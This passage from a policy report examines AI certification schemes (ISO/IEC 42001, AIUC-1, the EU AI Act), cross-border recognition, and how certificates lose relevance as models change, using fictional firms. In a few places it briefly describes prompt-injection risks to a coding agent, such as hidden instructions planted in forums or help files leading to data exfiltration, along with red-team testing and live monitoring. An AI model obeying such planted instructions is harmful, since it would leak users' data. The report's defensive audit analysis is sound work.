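Central payment exists only as a proposal from Anthropic, which suggested government or pooled funding. California's ban on fees that depend on the audit's result addresses the crudest form of pressure on auditors. The ban would not have changed much in Gujarat, where an auditor could lose the next year's contract over an unfavorable result even if the fee did not depend on it.

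Back-checks have made more progress. HITRUST reviews assessors' work, and accreditors watch some audits in person. Watching is a weaker check than repeating the measurements without the auditor, as the Gujarat engineers did at the same chimneys, because auditors are likely to take extra care when they know they are being watched.

Repeating measurements could be easier for AI products than for factories. A second team could rerun 200 of the attacks that AIUC's testers had tried on Lintwhistle's agent, using the same version of the agent. Some results would differ by chance, since a model may answer the same prompt in different ways. But if the first report recorded no successful attacks and the second team succeeded 15 times, the original testers would have to explain the difference. The scheme's owner could publish how often repeat tests confirmed each team's results, and pay the accurate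 teams more.

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is harder to recheck than a chimney emissions test. Particle emissions have a legal limit and an instrument to measure them, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether a risk assessment is adequate. A second auditor could still pull the same three release files and check whether the dates, approvals and test results match the first report. A central fund could pay for a random sample of these checks even without agreement on what makes an AI model good.

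## Whether one certificate can show compliance in many countries

Suppose Pellworth, the fictional British certifier, has audited Lintwhistle as carefully as anyone could, and Lintwhistle then offers its coding agent to a bank in Seoul. The bank's lawyers ask whether the agent complies with Korean law, and Lintwhistle's sales team sends them the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

The certificate would show that Lintwhistle complies with Korean law only if the bank accepted a British audit as competent work, the standard contained what Korean law requires, and Lintwhistle was doing what the law requires. A supplier that advertises a "globally recognised" certificate often has evidence only that people abroad accept the audit. The bank could trust Pellworth, but ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent of the Korean rule on labelling AI output. Even if the standard included that rule, Lintwhistle could pass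 its audit in March and release an unlabelled feature in June. A competitor could also obey the law without having a certificate.

### How accreditation crosses borders

Since 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), a non-profit society registered in New Zealand, has run the worldwide arrangement under which accreditation bodies accept one another's work. It replaced the IAF and ILAC, the IAF's counterpart for laboratories. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026) explains that six regional groups support the evaluations used in the arrangement. Evaluators from other accreditation bodies check an applicant body against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors. An applicant that passes signs the arrangement for listed kinds of work, and the other signatories treat its accreditations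 in those areas as equal to their own.

The handover is not finished. According to Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), most former members had transferred by mid-April. Global ACI (2026) announced in September that Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, had since joined. Existing certificates remain recognized during the handover, and signatories may keep using the old marks until about January 2029, so a buyer could see either the old or the new mark.

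European Accreditation calls its regional arrangement an "international passport to trade" and says that products and services need no new certification in each importing country. Hong Kong's accreditation service, HKAS, is more careful. It says in its *FAQ / Information* that foreign partners recognise its certificates as having the "same technical validity" as their own.

The accreditors' formal commitments are weaker. Lithuania's accreditation body agrees on Global ACI's signature sheet to follow the arrangement "to the best of our ability". The Asia-Pacific group's text, APAC (2021), has signatories "promote" the acceptance of certificates. Accreditation bodies cannot promise much more, because they have no power to tell their countries' regulators what to accept.

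Global ACI therefore asks governments to write the arrangement into their rules. Its model clause would require certificates from bodies whose accreditor has signed the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". If South Korea required ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and adopted this clause, Pellworth's certificate could count there under Korean law. In a country whose law doesn't require the standard, the clause would make no difference to Lintwhistle.

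IAF's *Scopes* distinguishes two degrees of recognition. Certificates are "equally reliable" if the certifiers follow the same general rules, such as those for auditing management systems. They are "equivalent" if signatories have also agreed to recognise certification to the particular standard. ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, is listed for this fuller recognition, but ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, isn't. Under the resolutions that Global ACI (2025) adopted in Bangkok, signatories carried over the scopes published at the end of 2025. *International Recognition*, from the American accreditor ANAB, doesn't list ISO/IEC 42001 among its recognised standards either, although ANAB accredits the firm that certified AWS.

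In *The new Global ACI Accreditation is not available for all ISO Standards*, the training company deGRANDSON counted nine endorsed management-system standards in April 2026 and concluded that accreditation for any other standard has no international recognition. That goes too far, since certifiers of AI management systems also work under the general rules, which the arrangement covers. But a buyer shouldn't assume that foreign accreditors have agreed to treat ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates the same way. Global ACI can add standards, so its current list is worth checking.

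CEPA calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark", which is a fair description of the market because customers in many countries ask for it. The formal arrangement has been slower to develop. BSI sought three national accreditations for the standard, and two of them would add little if one were accepted everywhere. This may be a sign that one is not enough, although some of BSI's clients may simply prefer a familiar national name.

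### What crosswalks lose

Even if a foreign country accepts the audit, the standard may not match that country's law. Companies usually compare the two with a crosswalk, a table that pairs the requirements of one document with those of another.

A careful crosswalk records how each pair of requirements is related. Under a method from the US standards institute NIST, two requirements can be equal, one can contain the other, they can overlap, or they can have nothing in common. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) applies this method to ISO/IEC 42001 and marks "no relationship" where the framework has no matching control. Some of these gaps are harmless, such as the one for the standard's opening clause, which describes the standard's scope and doesn't require a company to do anything.

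Partial matches cause more trouble. Adrian Saxton (2026) compared ISO/IEC 42001 with his own set of controls for companies adopting AI. Of the standard's 65 items, he matched 48 directly and 17 in part. A company could truthfully advertise that all 65 items have a match, though only 48, or 74%, match directly. One of the partial matches is the requirement to understand the organisation's context. Saxton links it to controls on strategy and on scanning for future developments, but notes that none of his controls requires an explicit analysis of the context for AI governance. A company that had adopted his whole framework would still need to do that analysis.

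Joining two crosswalks loses matches at each step. If 74% of one standard's items directly match a second standard, and 74% of the second standard's items directly match a law, only about 55% of the first standard's items would directly match the law. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the items that match in the first crosswalk may be more or less likely than the others to match in the second.

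Requirements that look the same in a crosswalk can still differ. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system will normally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities. SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, also normally allows 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. A crosswalk would probably put these duties side by side under "incident reporting". But a hiring tool that unlawfully rejected women could cause a serious incident in the EU, where the definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Californian definition concerns catastrophic risks, such as a developer losing control of a model and someone dying as a result. A company that relied on the crosswalk might have a fast, well-tested reporting procedure and still fail to report the hiring incident in the EU.

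No official body has settled which crosswalks are right, so until a regulator endorses one, it is its writer's opinion about where to look for evidence. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of authoritative crosswalks among the main obstacles to making AI rules work together across borders.

### Why Europe wrote its own standard

ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act are the clearest case of a standard resembling a law without matching it. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 already existed when the Act became law, and using it could have saved companies a good deal of work. But according to Adam Leon Smith's article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office signalled in May 2024 that the international standard did not fully match the Act. CEN and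 CENELEC wrote EN 18286 instead.

The two systems differ mainly in purpose. ISO/IEC describes its standard as helping an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives" and meet the requirements that apply to it. Under it, the law is one of several things a company has to take into account. Smith explains that "quality" in the European standard means compliance with the provider's obligations under the Act. He adds that this surprises people used to ordinary quality management, where the company and its customers largely decide what counts as good.

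Suppose Marrowby's hiring tool shortlists women less often than men. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a manager accept the difference as a remaining risk, judged by the company's own criteria. But Article 17 requires Marrowby's procedures to ensure that the product meets the Act's requirements on data and risk. An authority can disagree with Marrowby about what difference is justified, and if the bias is unlawful, the manager's acceptance doesn't change that.

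Smith also writes that ISO/IEC 42001 lets providers choose from a list of controls, which a standard for the Act can't do. AIQI Consortium writes that the international standard concerns an organisation's practices, while the Act concerns individual AI systems. Marrowby could get one department certified and leave a second hiring product outside the scope, but Article 17 would apply to both products.

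A company can still reuse much of its ISO/IEC 42001 work for EN 18286. The draft of EN 18286 included notes for companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 and an annex that maps the structure of one standard to the other. Marrowby could keep its internal audits and document control, but it would have to add a strategy for complying with the Act, monitoring of the tool after sale, and procedures for dealing with authorities. CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards and warns that small vendors may struggle with the cost.

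In March 2026 the international standard also became a European one, which ISO/IEC (2026) lists as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. "EN" means that European standards bodies have adopted it, not that it is a harmonised standard. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise certification to "the European standard for AI management", but the certificate would give it no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

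### One coding platform in four markets

In the table, Lintwhistle sells a general programming agent to the public in four places. It runs the agent from Bristol on another company's language model, which it has begun to adapt using its customers' code. Each row gives one duty under a law in force in late 2026, though other laws, such as privacy laws, would also apply.

| Market | Duty | Who verifies it | Does the British certificate count? |
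|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious (AI Act, Article 50) | Nobody before sale; market surveillance authorities can investigate | No; ISO/IEC 42001 creates no presumption under the Act |
| California | Publish a summary of the data it used to train or adapt the system (AB 2013) | Nobody before release; enforcement would come through the courts | No; the law requires the summary itself |
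| South Korea | Tell users in advance that the service uses generative AI, and label its output (AI Basic Act) | The science ministry, which can investigate but has put off fines for at least the first year | No; certification is voluntary and doesn't replace the notice |
| China | Complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion (2023 measures on generative AI) | The Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices | No; the company has to go through the Chinese procedure |

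The answer is no in all four cases, for different reasons. In the EU, California and South Korea, the laws require disclosure. A customer or an official can check for the notice in the agent or the summary on Lintwhistle's website. An auditor could also check whether the summary is true, but none of these laws requires Lintwhistle to hire one.

In China, the authorities do the checking themselves. A coding tool may not need to file, since the condition about public opinion fits a chatbot better and the measures don't cover services that a company doesn't offer to the public. If Lintwhistle had to file, its choice of model could be a bigger obstacle than the paperwork. In technical requirements issued in 2024, China told providers to build only on models already filed with the authorities. Lintwhistle would then have to use a Chinese model in place of the one its British customers use, so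 the agent that Pellworth saw in Bristol would differ from the one on sale in Shanghai.

The table would change again if Marrowby's tool were used for hiring. South Korea treats hiring AI as "high-impact", so the tool would need risk management and human oversight there. The Korean Act directs companies to try to get high-impact AI certified beforehand and public bodies to favour certified products. A certificate would therefore have some legal value there, but a British one would not automatically count.

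In California, the heaviest AI duties would fall on the company that trained the model, if it is a large frontier developer. Lintwhistle's certificate can't show whether that company has met them.

### The case for a common layer

Faveri and colleagues nevertheless want certification to become the "unifying layer" between different legal systems. Their paper, from a Canadian centre for AI policy, appeared online in January 2026. They want countries to agree on a few core standards and add their own requirements, but don't expect them to adopt the same law. Their model is the internet, where a small set of shared protocols lets very different networks exchange data.

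With certification, a regulator who does not know how another country's officials work could still trust the findings of an accredited auditor who follows a shared method. The paper proposes one standard with two certificates, one for the company's management system and one for the product. Accreditation bodies would extend their existing arrangement to AI, and governments would create demand by favouring certified systems when they buy.

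The product certificate would fill the most obvious gap in ISO/IEC 42001, and the plan could save a lot of repeated work. Suppose four governments each required a ten-day audit of Lintwhistle, and six of those days covered the same things, such as release records and access to customers' data. Separate audits would take 40 days. If one team did the common part and each country needed only four more days, the total would be 22. At the $2,000 a day assumed earlier, Lintwhistle would save $36,000, which matters more to a firm with 12 people working on AI than to Google.

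The paper cites two historical precedents. In 1865, twenty nations agreed on common telegraph standards before incompatible systems had become entrenched. More recently, the NanoDefine project brought together laboratories and regulators from 11 European countries to work out how to test whether a material counts as a nanomaterial. Regulators adopted its methods because other laboratories could check the results.

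NanoDefine is good evidence for shared tests but weaker evidence for a layer between legal systems, because the European Commission had already recommended a definition of a nanomaterial and the laboratories only had to find a reliable way to apply it. AI regulators haven't agreed on what an auditor should measure. The EU's INSPIRE Directive, another of the paper's cases, fits their situation better. It required member states to make their geographical data compatible, and it had legal force and considerable funding behind it, but Greece and Italy still kept separate systems for domestic use.

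Google's charitable arm paid for the paper, and one of its four authors works for Armilla AI, which insures AI products. Large AI companies and insurers would benefit from a widely accepted certificate, as would small exporters. The paper's ties to Google and Armilla AI are a reason to want independent evidence of the savings, though they don't make the argument wrong.

### The case against a worldwide certificate

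Whether an AI product is legal depends partly on what the customer does with it. An employer in Dublin who uses an office chatbot to score job applicants changes which rules apply without altering the chatbot. The chatbot's maker could hold a valid certificate for office use, but it wouldn't cover scoring applicants. A certifier could examine each use separately, but ten uses in four jurisdictions would require 40 legal conclusions, and customers will still find uses that the certifier didn't examine.

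Laws can also require opposite things. If a user asks Lintwhistle's agent for a program that gets around China's internet filters, most customers in Bristol would consider a refusal a defect. But helping could break the law in Shanghai, so no single test result could be a pass in both places. Faveri and colleagues concede the general point, writing that China's pursuit of sovereign AI and the EU's emphasis on rights create requirements that technical standards "alone cannot reconcile".

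A partial solution would be for auditors in every country to test whether the agent reliably applies the policy that Lintwhistle has set for the user's location. This would be useful because a policy that works only most of the time is a problem in any country. Someone who knows Chinese law would still have to decide whether the policy for Shanghai states that law correctly.

The hardest limit is political, because governments have the final say on what is legal in their territory and courts decide what the law means. Even in the EU, following a harmonised standard creates only a presumption of compliance, which an authority can challenge, and a foreign certificate could hardly bind that authority more firmly. Governments may also refuse to recognise a certificate for reasons unrelated to the quality of the audit, such as security or protecting local companies.

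Faveri and colleagues say certification benefits regulators by giving them "political cover", because they can point to an accredited third party. That cover could just as easily make regulators careless. In Gujarat, engineers had to repeat measurements at the chimneys to show how unreliable the pollution audits were. A regulator relying on auditors in another country would find such checks harder to arrange.

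These objections rule out a certificate that shows compliance everywhere. They are much weaker against a narrower proposal, in which auditors share their evidence and each country draws its own legal conclusion.

### Article 39 and partial recognition

The AI Act already allows one kind of partial recognition. Under the European Commission's *Article 39*, an assessment body from outside the EU may do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU. The body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The provision applies from 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39*. Under the European Commission's *Recital 127*, the Commission should pursue such agreements, in line with the EU's commitments under world trade rules.

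British assessors could act as EU notified bodies until the Brexit transition ended in December 2020, and the trade agreement that followed did not restore that right. If a new agreement covered the AI Act and Pellworth qualified, Pellworth could assess a face-recognition system in Leeds for sale in the EU, but it would have to apply EU law. The EU would recognise Pellworth's competence to do this, but it would not accept compliance with British law instead or give Pellworth's ISO/IEC 42001 certificates any more weight than before.

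Article 39 wouldn't help Lintwhistle or Marrowby much, because neither needs a notified body. But a few competent assessors in Japan or Canada could ease the shortage for biometric companies.

Trade agreements that recognise foreign assessors have existed for decades. The EU has them with Japan, Canada, the United States and others, usually for listed products such as radio equipment. An agreement on radios doesn't cover AI unless both sides add it, and when they do, they can build on the accreditors' work. An older arrangement among the Asia-Pacific governments in APEC lets them rely on recognition between accreditation systems, though its text describes it as "an expression of intent".

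Recognition can also lapse. In May 2021, new EU rules on medical devices took effect before the EU and Switzerland had updated their agreement. Swiss manufacturers then needed a representative in the EU and new labels, although their devices had not changed. AI law changes faster than medical device law, so an agreement on AI would need a quick way to add new requirements and a transition period for companies when the requirements change.

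Countries could also recognise compliance with one duty at a time. Faveri and colleagues mention a 2025 letter in which OpenAI asked California's governor to accept the EU's code of practice, or agreements with a federal AI centre, as ways of complying with state rules. California took up a small part of this idea in SB 53, which lets the state designate federal incident-reporting rules at least as strict as its own that developers can follow instead. The law has no similar provision for foreign rules. Incident reports would be a sensible place to try one, because two governments could agree on a common form even if they disagreed about which incidents a company must report.

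Test results may be easier still to share. A laboratory in Maryland can measure how often a face-recognition system confuses two people, and whether it does so more often for Black women than for white men. A notified body in Munich could check the laboratory's method, rerun a sample and use the figures to decide whether the error rates are acceptable under EU law. A regulator in Seoul could use the same figures and reach a different decision.

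## What happens to a certificate when the model changes

The Maryland laboratory's figures are useful in Munich and Seoul only while the system on sale is the one the laboratory tested. AI platforms change much faster than most certified products. Suppose AIUC's testers attack Lintwhistle's coding agent in March and it resists every attempt. In April, Osterfield, which hosts the agent's language model, replaces that model with a newer one. The agent keeps its name, price and badge, but the March results are for a version that Lintwhistle no longer sells.

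When the model changes, test results for the product itself go out of date fastest. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still means something if Lintwhistle put the new model through its release procedure. A later change can make a SOC 2 Type 2 report less useful but not wrong.

### What can change after an audit

In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC lists the changes that should lead a bank to reassess an AI agent. The table applies the main ones to Lintwhistle. (The system prompt is the standing set of instructions that a company gives the model before any user's request.)

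| What changes | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Lintwhistle trains the model further on customers' code | The agent repeats one customer's code to another |
| System prompt | An engineer removes the instruction to ask before deleting files | The agent deletes files without asking |
| Tools | The agent gains the ability to send email | A hidden instruction can now get data out of the company |
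| Safeguards | Staff loosen an input filter after complaints about false alarms | Attacks that the filter used to stop get through |
| Data | The agent starts reading public forums for answers | Anyone can plant instructions there |
| Supplier's model | Osterfield substitutes a newer model | Almost any behaviour could differ |

AIUC's list also includes changes that don't alter the software, such as a new group of customers or a new threat. If a researcher publishes a new method of attack the day after the test, the agent becomes less safe even though Lintwhistle hasn't changed it.

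The easiest change to miss is a change in the supplier's model. Many suppliers offer a model under a general name that always points to the latest version, alongside dated versions that stay the same. A company that uses the general name can receive a new model without changing its own code.

In a draft requirement, HITRUST asks companies to document, test and approve every model change before deployment, and to review the release notes when they upgrade an outside supplier's model. This works only if the supplier announces the change and describes it in enough detail. Lintwhistle couldn't learn from a note about "better coding performance" whether the new model is more likely to obey an instruction hidden in a help file.

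### How quickly new models arrive

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. By July the company was running GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra followed. Anthropic published its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February. It had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, by late April and was reporting on Claude Sonnet 5 by June.

These dates suggest that each company releases a new model every two or three months. Each customer has to switch less often, because the models belong to different product lines and a customer using Opus doesn't have to move to Sonnet. But platforms also change their prompts, tools and filters between model releases, so one change a month is a cautious assumption for a coding agent.

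IntuitionLabs, which writes for drug and medical companies, describes the same problem among firms that must validate their software for regulated work. Suppliers retire, rename and replace models within months. Firms could not afford to fully revalidate their software each time, but if they ignored the updates, a system could get worse without anyone noticing.

### What each scheme does about a change

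| Scheme | Routine outside check | Response to a change |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Surveillance audit every year | The company repeats its own risk and impact assessments if the change is significant |
| AI Controls Matrix | Independent audit at least once a year | The auditor checks that the audits include material changes |
| AIUC-1 | Attacks at least every three months; an auditor's visit every year | The company tests and approves the change itself |
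| AI Act, with a notified body | Periodic audits by that body | New assessment after a substantial modification |
| AI Act, self-assessment | None, though authorities can investigate | The provider assesses the system again after a substantial modification |

Under ISO/IEC 42001, Lintwhistle must tell its certifier about major changes to its management system. A new model isn't necessarily a major change, since the policies, staff and procedures may all stay the same. The certifier might hear about Osterfield's substitution only at the next surveillance audit. StartISO's *Module 5*, a training course, puts the first surveillance audit at nine to 12 months after certification.

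The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tell auditors to confirm that yearly audits cover material changes. That puts the changes in scope, but an auditor might not examine a change made in April until the following March.

AIUC-1 checks more often, with outside testing every quarter. Under requirement E004, the company must also decide which changes need formal approval and name someone to approve each kind. AIUC's examples include choosing a different model, adding or removing a safeguard, and anything that moves test scores by 10% in either direction. Requirement C002 calls for internal testing before such a change goes live. Neither requirement calls for outside testing of the change, which may have to wait until the next quarterly round. AIUC's advice to banks is stricter and recommends reassessment after any material change.

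Zeltser says the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly retest. Buyers should also ask which model version the retest covered.

A few assessors do treat a new model version as a reason to reassess. The AI Assurance Lab at the University of Massachusetts' medical school, which assesses clinical AI, lists a new model or system version first among the changes that may require reassessment, along with material changes to prompts and to the sources the system consults.

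### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the firmest rule on change. Under *Article 43*, a high-risk system that has already passed a conformity assessment needs a new one after a substantial modification, even if the current customer keeps using it. Under *Recital 128*, a system counts as new if a change may affect its compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, or if its intended purpose changes.

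Marrowby's hiring tool sends CVs to another company's model for scoring. A replacement model could change both the tool's accuracy and the difference between its shortlisting rates for women and men, which the Act's requirements cover. Replacing the model therefore seems to need a new assessment at least as much as replacing the operating system would.

Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, but only for changes that the provider determined at the time of the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. A tool that adjusts its scoring as recruiters give feedback could qualify. Marrowby's tool doesn't learn in this way, so the exception doesn't cover a scheduled move to a new model.

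A change that the original assessment foresaw is not a substantial modification, so if Marrowby had assessed a future change of model in detail, its lawyers could also argue that no new assessment was due. An authority might reply that nobody can assess a model that doesn't exist yet. The authority seems to have the better case, unless the plan sets limits that the new model must meet before it goes live.

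Official guidance could settle what happens to a certificate when the model changes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) deal only with whether a system is high-risk, and the Commission promises further guidelines on the duties that follow. The conformity assessment guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a section on substantial modification.

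Even a clear rule would give Marrowby's applicants limited protection, because Marrowby assesses its own tool. Marrowby would decide whether a change was substantial, carry out any new assessment and approve its own plan for future changes. A face-recognition company that needs a notified body has less freedom, because Annex VII requires it to tell that body about any intended change that could affect compliance. The body then decides whether to require a new assessment or issue a supplement to the certificate.

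The European Commission's *Article 44* limits these certificates to four years for systems listed in Annex III and five for AI in regulated products, with extensions after reassessment. If a new model comes out every three months, a four-year certificate could outlast 16 models, so the expiry date does little to keep it current. More importantly, a notified body that finds a system no longer meets the requirements must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate before it expires, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. Marrowby has only its own declaration, not a certificate, and Article 44 sets no expiry date for declarations.

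The exemption for systems already on sale could also discourage updates. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), one unit sold lawfully before the rules apply exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays unchanged. If Marrowby launches before December 2027, it could avoid a good deal of work by keeping its old scoring model for years, even if a newer one ranked applicants more fairly.

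### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

When a company applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device with AI software, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with the application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the planned changes without applying again, as long as it follows the agreed procedure.

The plan has to be specific. Aurora TIC's *FDA's Predetermined Change Control Plan*, a guide for manufacturers, contrasts a vague promise to improve performance with a change such as moving a classification threshold from 0.72 to somewhere between 0.65 and 0.80. The company must also explain how it will test each change and manage the data, and it must assess the benefits and risks.

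Suppose the device flags a scan that may show a tumour when the scan's score is above a threshold. A lower threshold finds more tumours but raises more false alarms. The company can test thresholds of 0.65, 0.72 and 0.80 on a few thousand scans with known diagnoses before it asks for approval, so the FDA knows quite well what effect the changes it approves will have.

A plan for Lintwhistle's agent could use the same method. The plan might allow any new version of the same supplier's model that completes at least 85% of the company's 400 coding tasks and resists a fixed set of attacks, as long as the agent gets no new tools or permissions. An auditor would have to review any other change before release.

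A new language model can differ from the old one in ways the plan doesn't cover. It might pass all the planned tests and also be much better at finding flaws in other companies' software. The plan can limit the agent's permissions, as the tumour device's plan limits the threshold, but it can't set limits on everything the model might try.

The FDA also reviews the plan itself. Under E004, Lintwhistle would write its own list of changes that need approval and choose who approves them. An outside auditor could at least examine the list and the pass marks in advance, which would take less time than examining every release.

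### How long the tested version stays in use

A simple calculation shows how much the interval between tests matters. Let r be the average number of changes per month and T the number of months between tests. If changes arrive at random, the chance that none has occurred by t months after a test is e^(−rt). The average of that chance over the whole interval gives the share of time during which customers are using the version that the testers examined:

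(1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

If the model changes once a month and is tested once a year, r is 1 and T is 12, so the share is about 8%, or one month in the year. Quarterly tests raise it to 32% and monthly tests to 63%.

Most changes don't matter, however. A new button colour can't make the agent leak a password, and a corrected spelling in the system prompt probably won't either. So r should count only the changes that could alter the test results. The table keeps the total at 12 changes a year and varies the number that matter.

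| Changes that matter | Yearly test | Quarterly test | Monthly test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8% | 32% | 63% |
| 3 of the 12 | 32% | 70% | 88% |
| 1 of the 12 | 63% | 88% | 96% |

A company that could reliably identify the three important changes would therefore do as well with yearly tests as a company that had to count all 12 with quarterly tests. Identifying those three is difficult because changing a single word in a system prompt can change how an agent treats a request, while a new model may behave much like the old one on the tasks a customer cares about.

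The formula also assumes that changes arrive independently at a steady rate, that the company never goes back to an old version and that testing takes no time. In practice, releases are often closer to a regular schedule. If a new version came out on the first of every month and the testers arrived on a random day, a quarterly test would cover only about 17% of the time, because on average half the month would already have passed. If the testers always arrived on release day, a quarterly test would cover 33% of the time and a monthly test would cover all of it. Tying tests to releases can help more than adding tests at fixed dates.

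Delays make the figures worse. If the report on a quarterly test takes two weeks to reach customers, the latest report describes the version in use only about 19% of the time. A first certification takes longer. Sigman puts a typical AIUC-1 assessment at four to eight weeks. If the product changed at random once a month on average, the chance of it staying the same throughout would be about 40% for a four-week assessment and 16% for an eight-week one.

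These percentages show only how often the test evidence is about the product in use. They don't measure the probability that the product is safe, since a new version may be safer than the one tested, and a new attack can still succeed against a version that never changes.

### Keeping the evidence current

Lintwhistle could have avoided April's surprise by asking Osterfield for a dated version of the model. The March results would then have stayed relevant for as long as Lintwhistle left its own prompt, tools and filters unchanged. This is easy to arrange, but Lintwhistle would miss improvements and some security fixes, and Osterfield would eventually retire the old version. Osterfield may also keep adjusting its own filters around a fixed model, so Lintwhistle would need Osterfield to state in the contract exactly what stays fixed.

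When the old version does retire, a change trigger determines what happens next. AIUC suggests that banks identify which risks, controls and tests a change affects and reassess only those, if they can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. The savings could be large. Suppose a full reassessment of the agent takes six auditor-days, a targeted one takes two, and a day costs $2,000. Full reassessments after all 12 changes in a year would cost $144,000, while targeted ones after only the three changes that require them would cost $12,000.

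A trigger misses changes that nobody reports, and it can also miss a series of small ones. Suppose an agent completes 97% of its test tasks in the audit, and each of the next three updates lowers the score by 4%. The score falls to 93%, then 89%, then 86%. No single update reaches AIUC's example of a 10% change, and the agent still meets Lintwhistle's 85% pass mark, but its score has fallen by more than 10% since the audit. The rule should compare each new version with the audited version as well as the previous one.

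Lintwhistle would need regression tests to notice such a decline. These tests run automatically after every change and check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. Once they exist, each run takes little more than computing time, and an outside auditor could keep some of the tasks secret so that engineers can't tune the agent to them.

A small drop in performance, such as from 90% to 87% on 400 tasks, could still easily be chance. Changes in rare failures are even harder to detect. If an update raised the agent's failure rate under attack from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, a test of 5,000 independent attacks would still have about a 61% chance of producing no failures. Regression tests also reuse old questions, so they reveal little about dangerous abilities that only the new model has.

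Live monitoring can catch some of what the tests miss, because it tracks what the agent does for real customers. Most of the expense comes from checking alerts. Suppose the agent carries out 200,000 tasks a month and 20 of them cause harm. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would produce 18 useful alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Staff would have to read customers' code to tell them apart, which creates a privacy problem. The monitor would also find some failures only after they had caused harm.

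AIUC-1 requires companies to keep logs, but according to AIUC's submission, the requirement to monitor risk categories (C008) applies only "when selected". A certified agent may therefore not be continuously monitored, and a buyer who wants that would need to check whether the vendor selected C008.

Brundage and colleagues would go further. They warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They would therefore have auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer held. For Lintwhistle, the certifier could record the model version, system prompt, tools and permissions, and a public page would show "due for reassessment" as soon as the running product differed from that record.

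Customers could then see changes that the badge doesn't show, but a strict rule would leave them without a valid certificate much of the time. If changes came at random, averaging one a month, and each suspended the certificate for half a month while testers checked it, the certificate would be valid only about 61% of the time. If only a quarter of the changes triggered a suspension, that would rise to 88%. Lintwhistle might also delay an urgent security fix to protect its certificate, leaving customers less safe. A short grace period for emergency fixes, with a test afterwards, would remove most of that temptation. The page would still show a valid certificate if Osterfield changed the model without telling anyone.

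Because each method misses something different, Brundage and colleagues recommend combining them. Auditors would periodically examine in depth the matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. They would review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to watch for changes in settings and behaviour. Lintwhistle could start with a dated model version and regression tests. It can afford both, and it doesn't have to wait for a certifier to change its rules.

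### When the standard is out of date

Retesting a product every week would not help if the test came from an outdated standard. An agent could pass every test and still be vulnerable to a method of attack that the standard's writers had never considered.

Formal standards take years. The first AI Act standard took legal effect in October 2026, more than three years after the Commission requested the standards. The AICPA's proposed update to the SOC 2 criteria would not apply until the end of 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic will probably have replaced their current models several times by then.

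Guidance on the law has been slow too. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the guidelines on classification were due in February 2026 and appeared in draft on 19 May. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The amending regulation gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. If the Commission publishes them on that date, Marrowby would have three months to use them before the rules apply to its tool.

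Article 43 of the Act lets the Commission change some things without a new law. The Commission can update the assessment procedures in Annexes VI and VII in light of technical progress. It can also extend assessment by notified bodies to other uses in Annex III, including hiring, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity. The shortage of those bodies makes an early extension unlikely.

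Private standards can change faster. Fin describes AIUC-1 as "refreshed quarterly", and the July 2026 release added requirements for coding agents that a formal committee might have debated for years. But frequent updates give outsiders less time to object, and two vendors certified six months apart may have met different requirements. A buyer who compares an old report with a new one could also think that a requirement had disappeared, because in early 2026 AIUC merged its requirement to document change approvals (E007) into E004.

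Frequent releases don't guarantee that every part is current either. Requirement B001 in the July 2026 text suggests that testers draw on the 2023 edition of NIST's classification of attacks, but AIUC cited the 2025 edition in its submission to the Financial Stability Board that same month.

Some requirements go out of date much more slowly than others. A rule that an agent may use only the tools its task needs will still make sense for next year's models, whereas a list of known attacks may be outdated within months. Standards bodies could keep the lasting rules in the main text, where changes need wide agreement, and let a smaller technical group update the attack list every few weeks. Certificates would then have to give the date of the attack list as well as the edition of the standard.

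## Whether certified companies and products do better

A current certificate helps a buyer choose only if certified products fail less often than uncertified ones. Studies that test this for AI are hard to find. ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023 and AIUC-1 from 2025, so researchers have had little time to follow certified companies.

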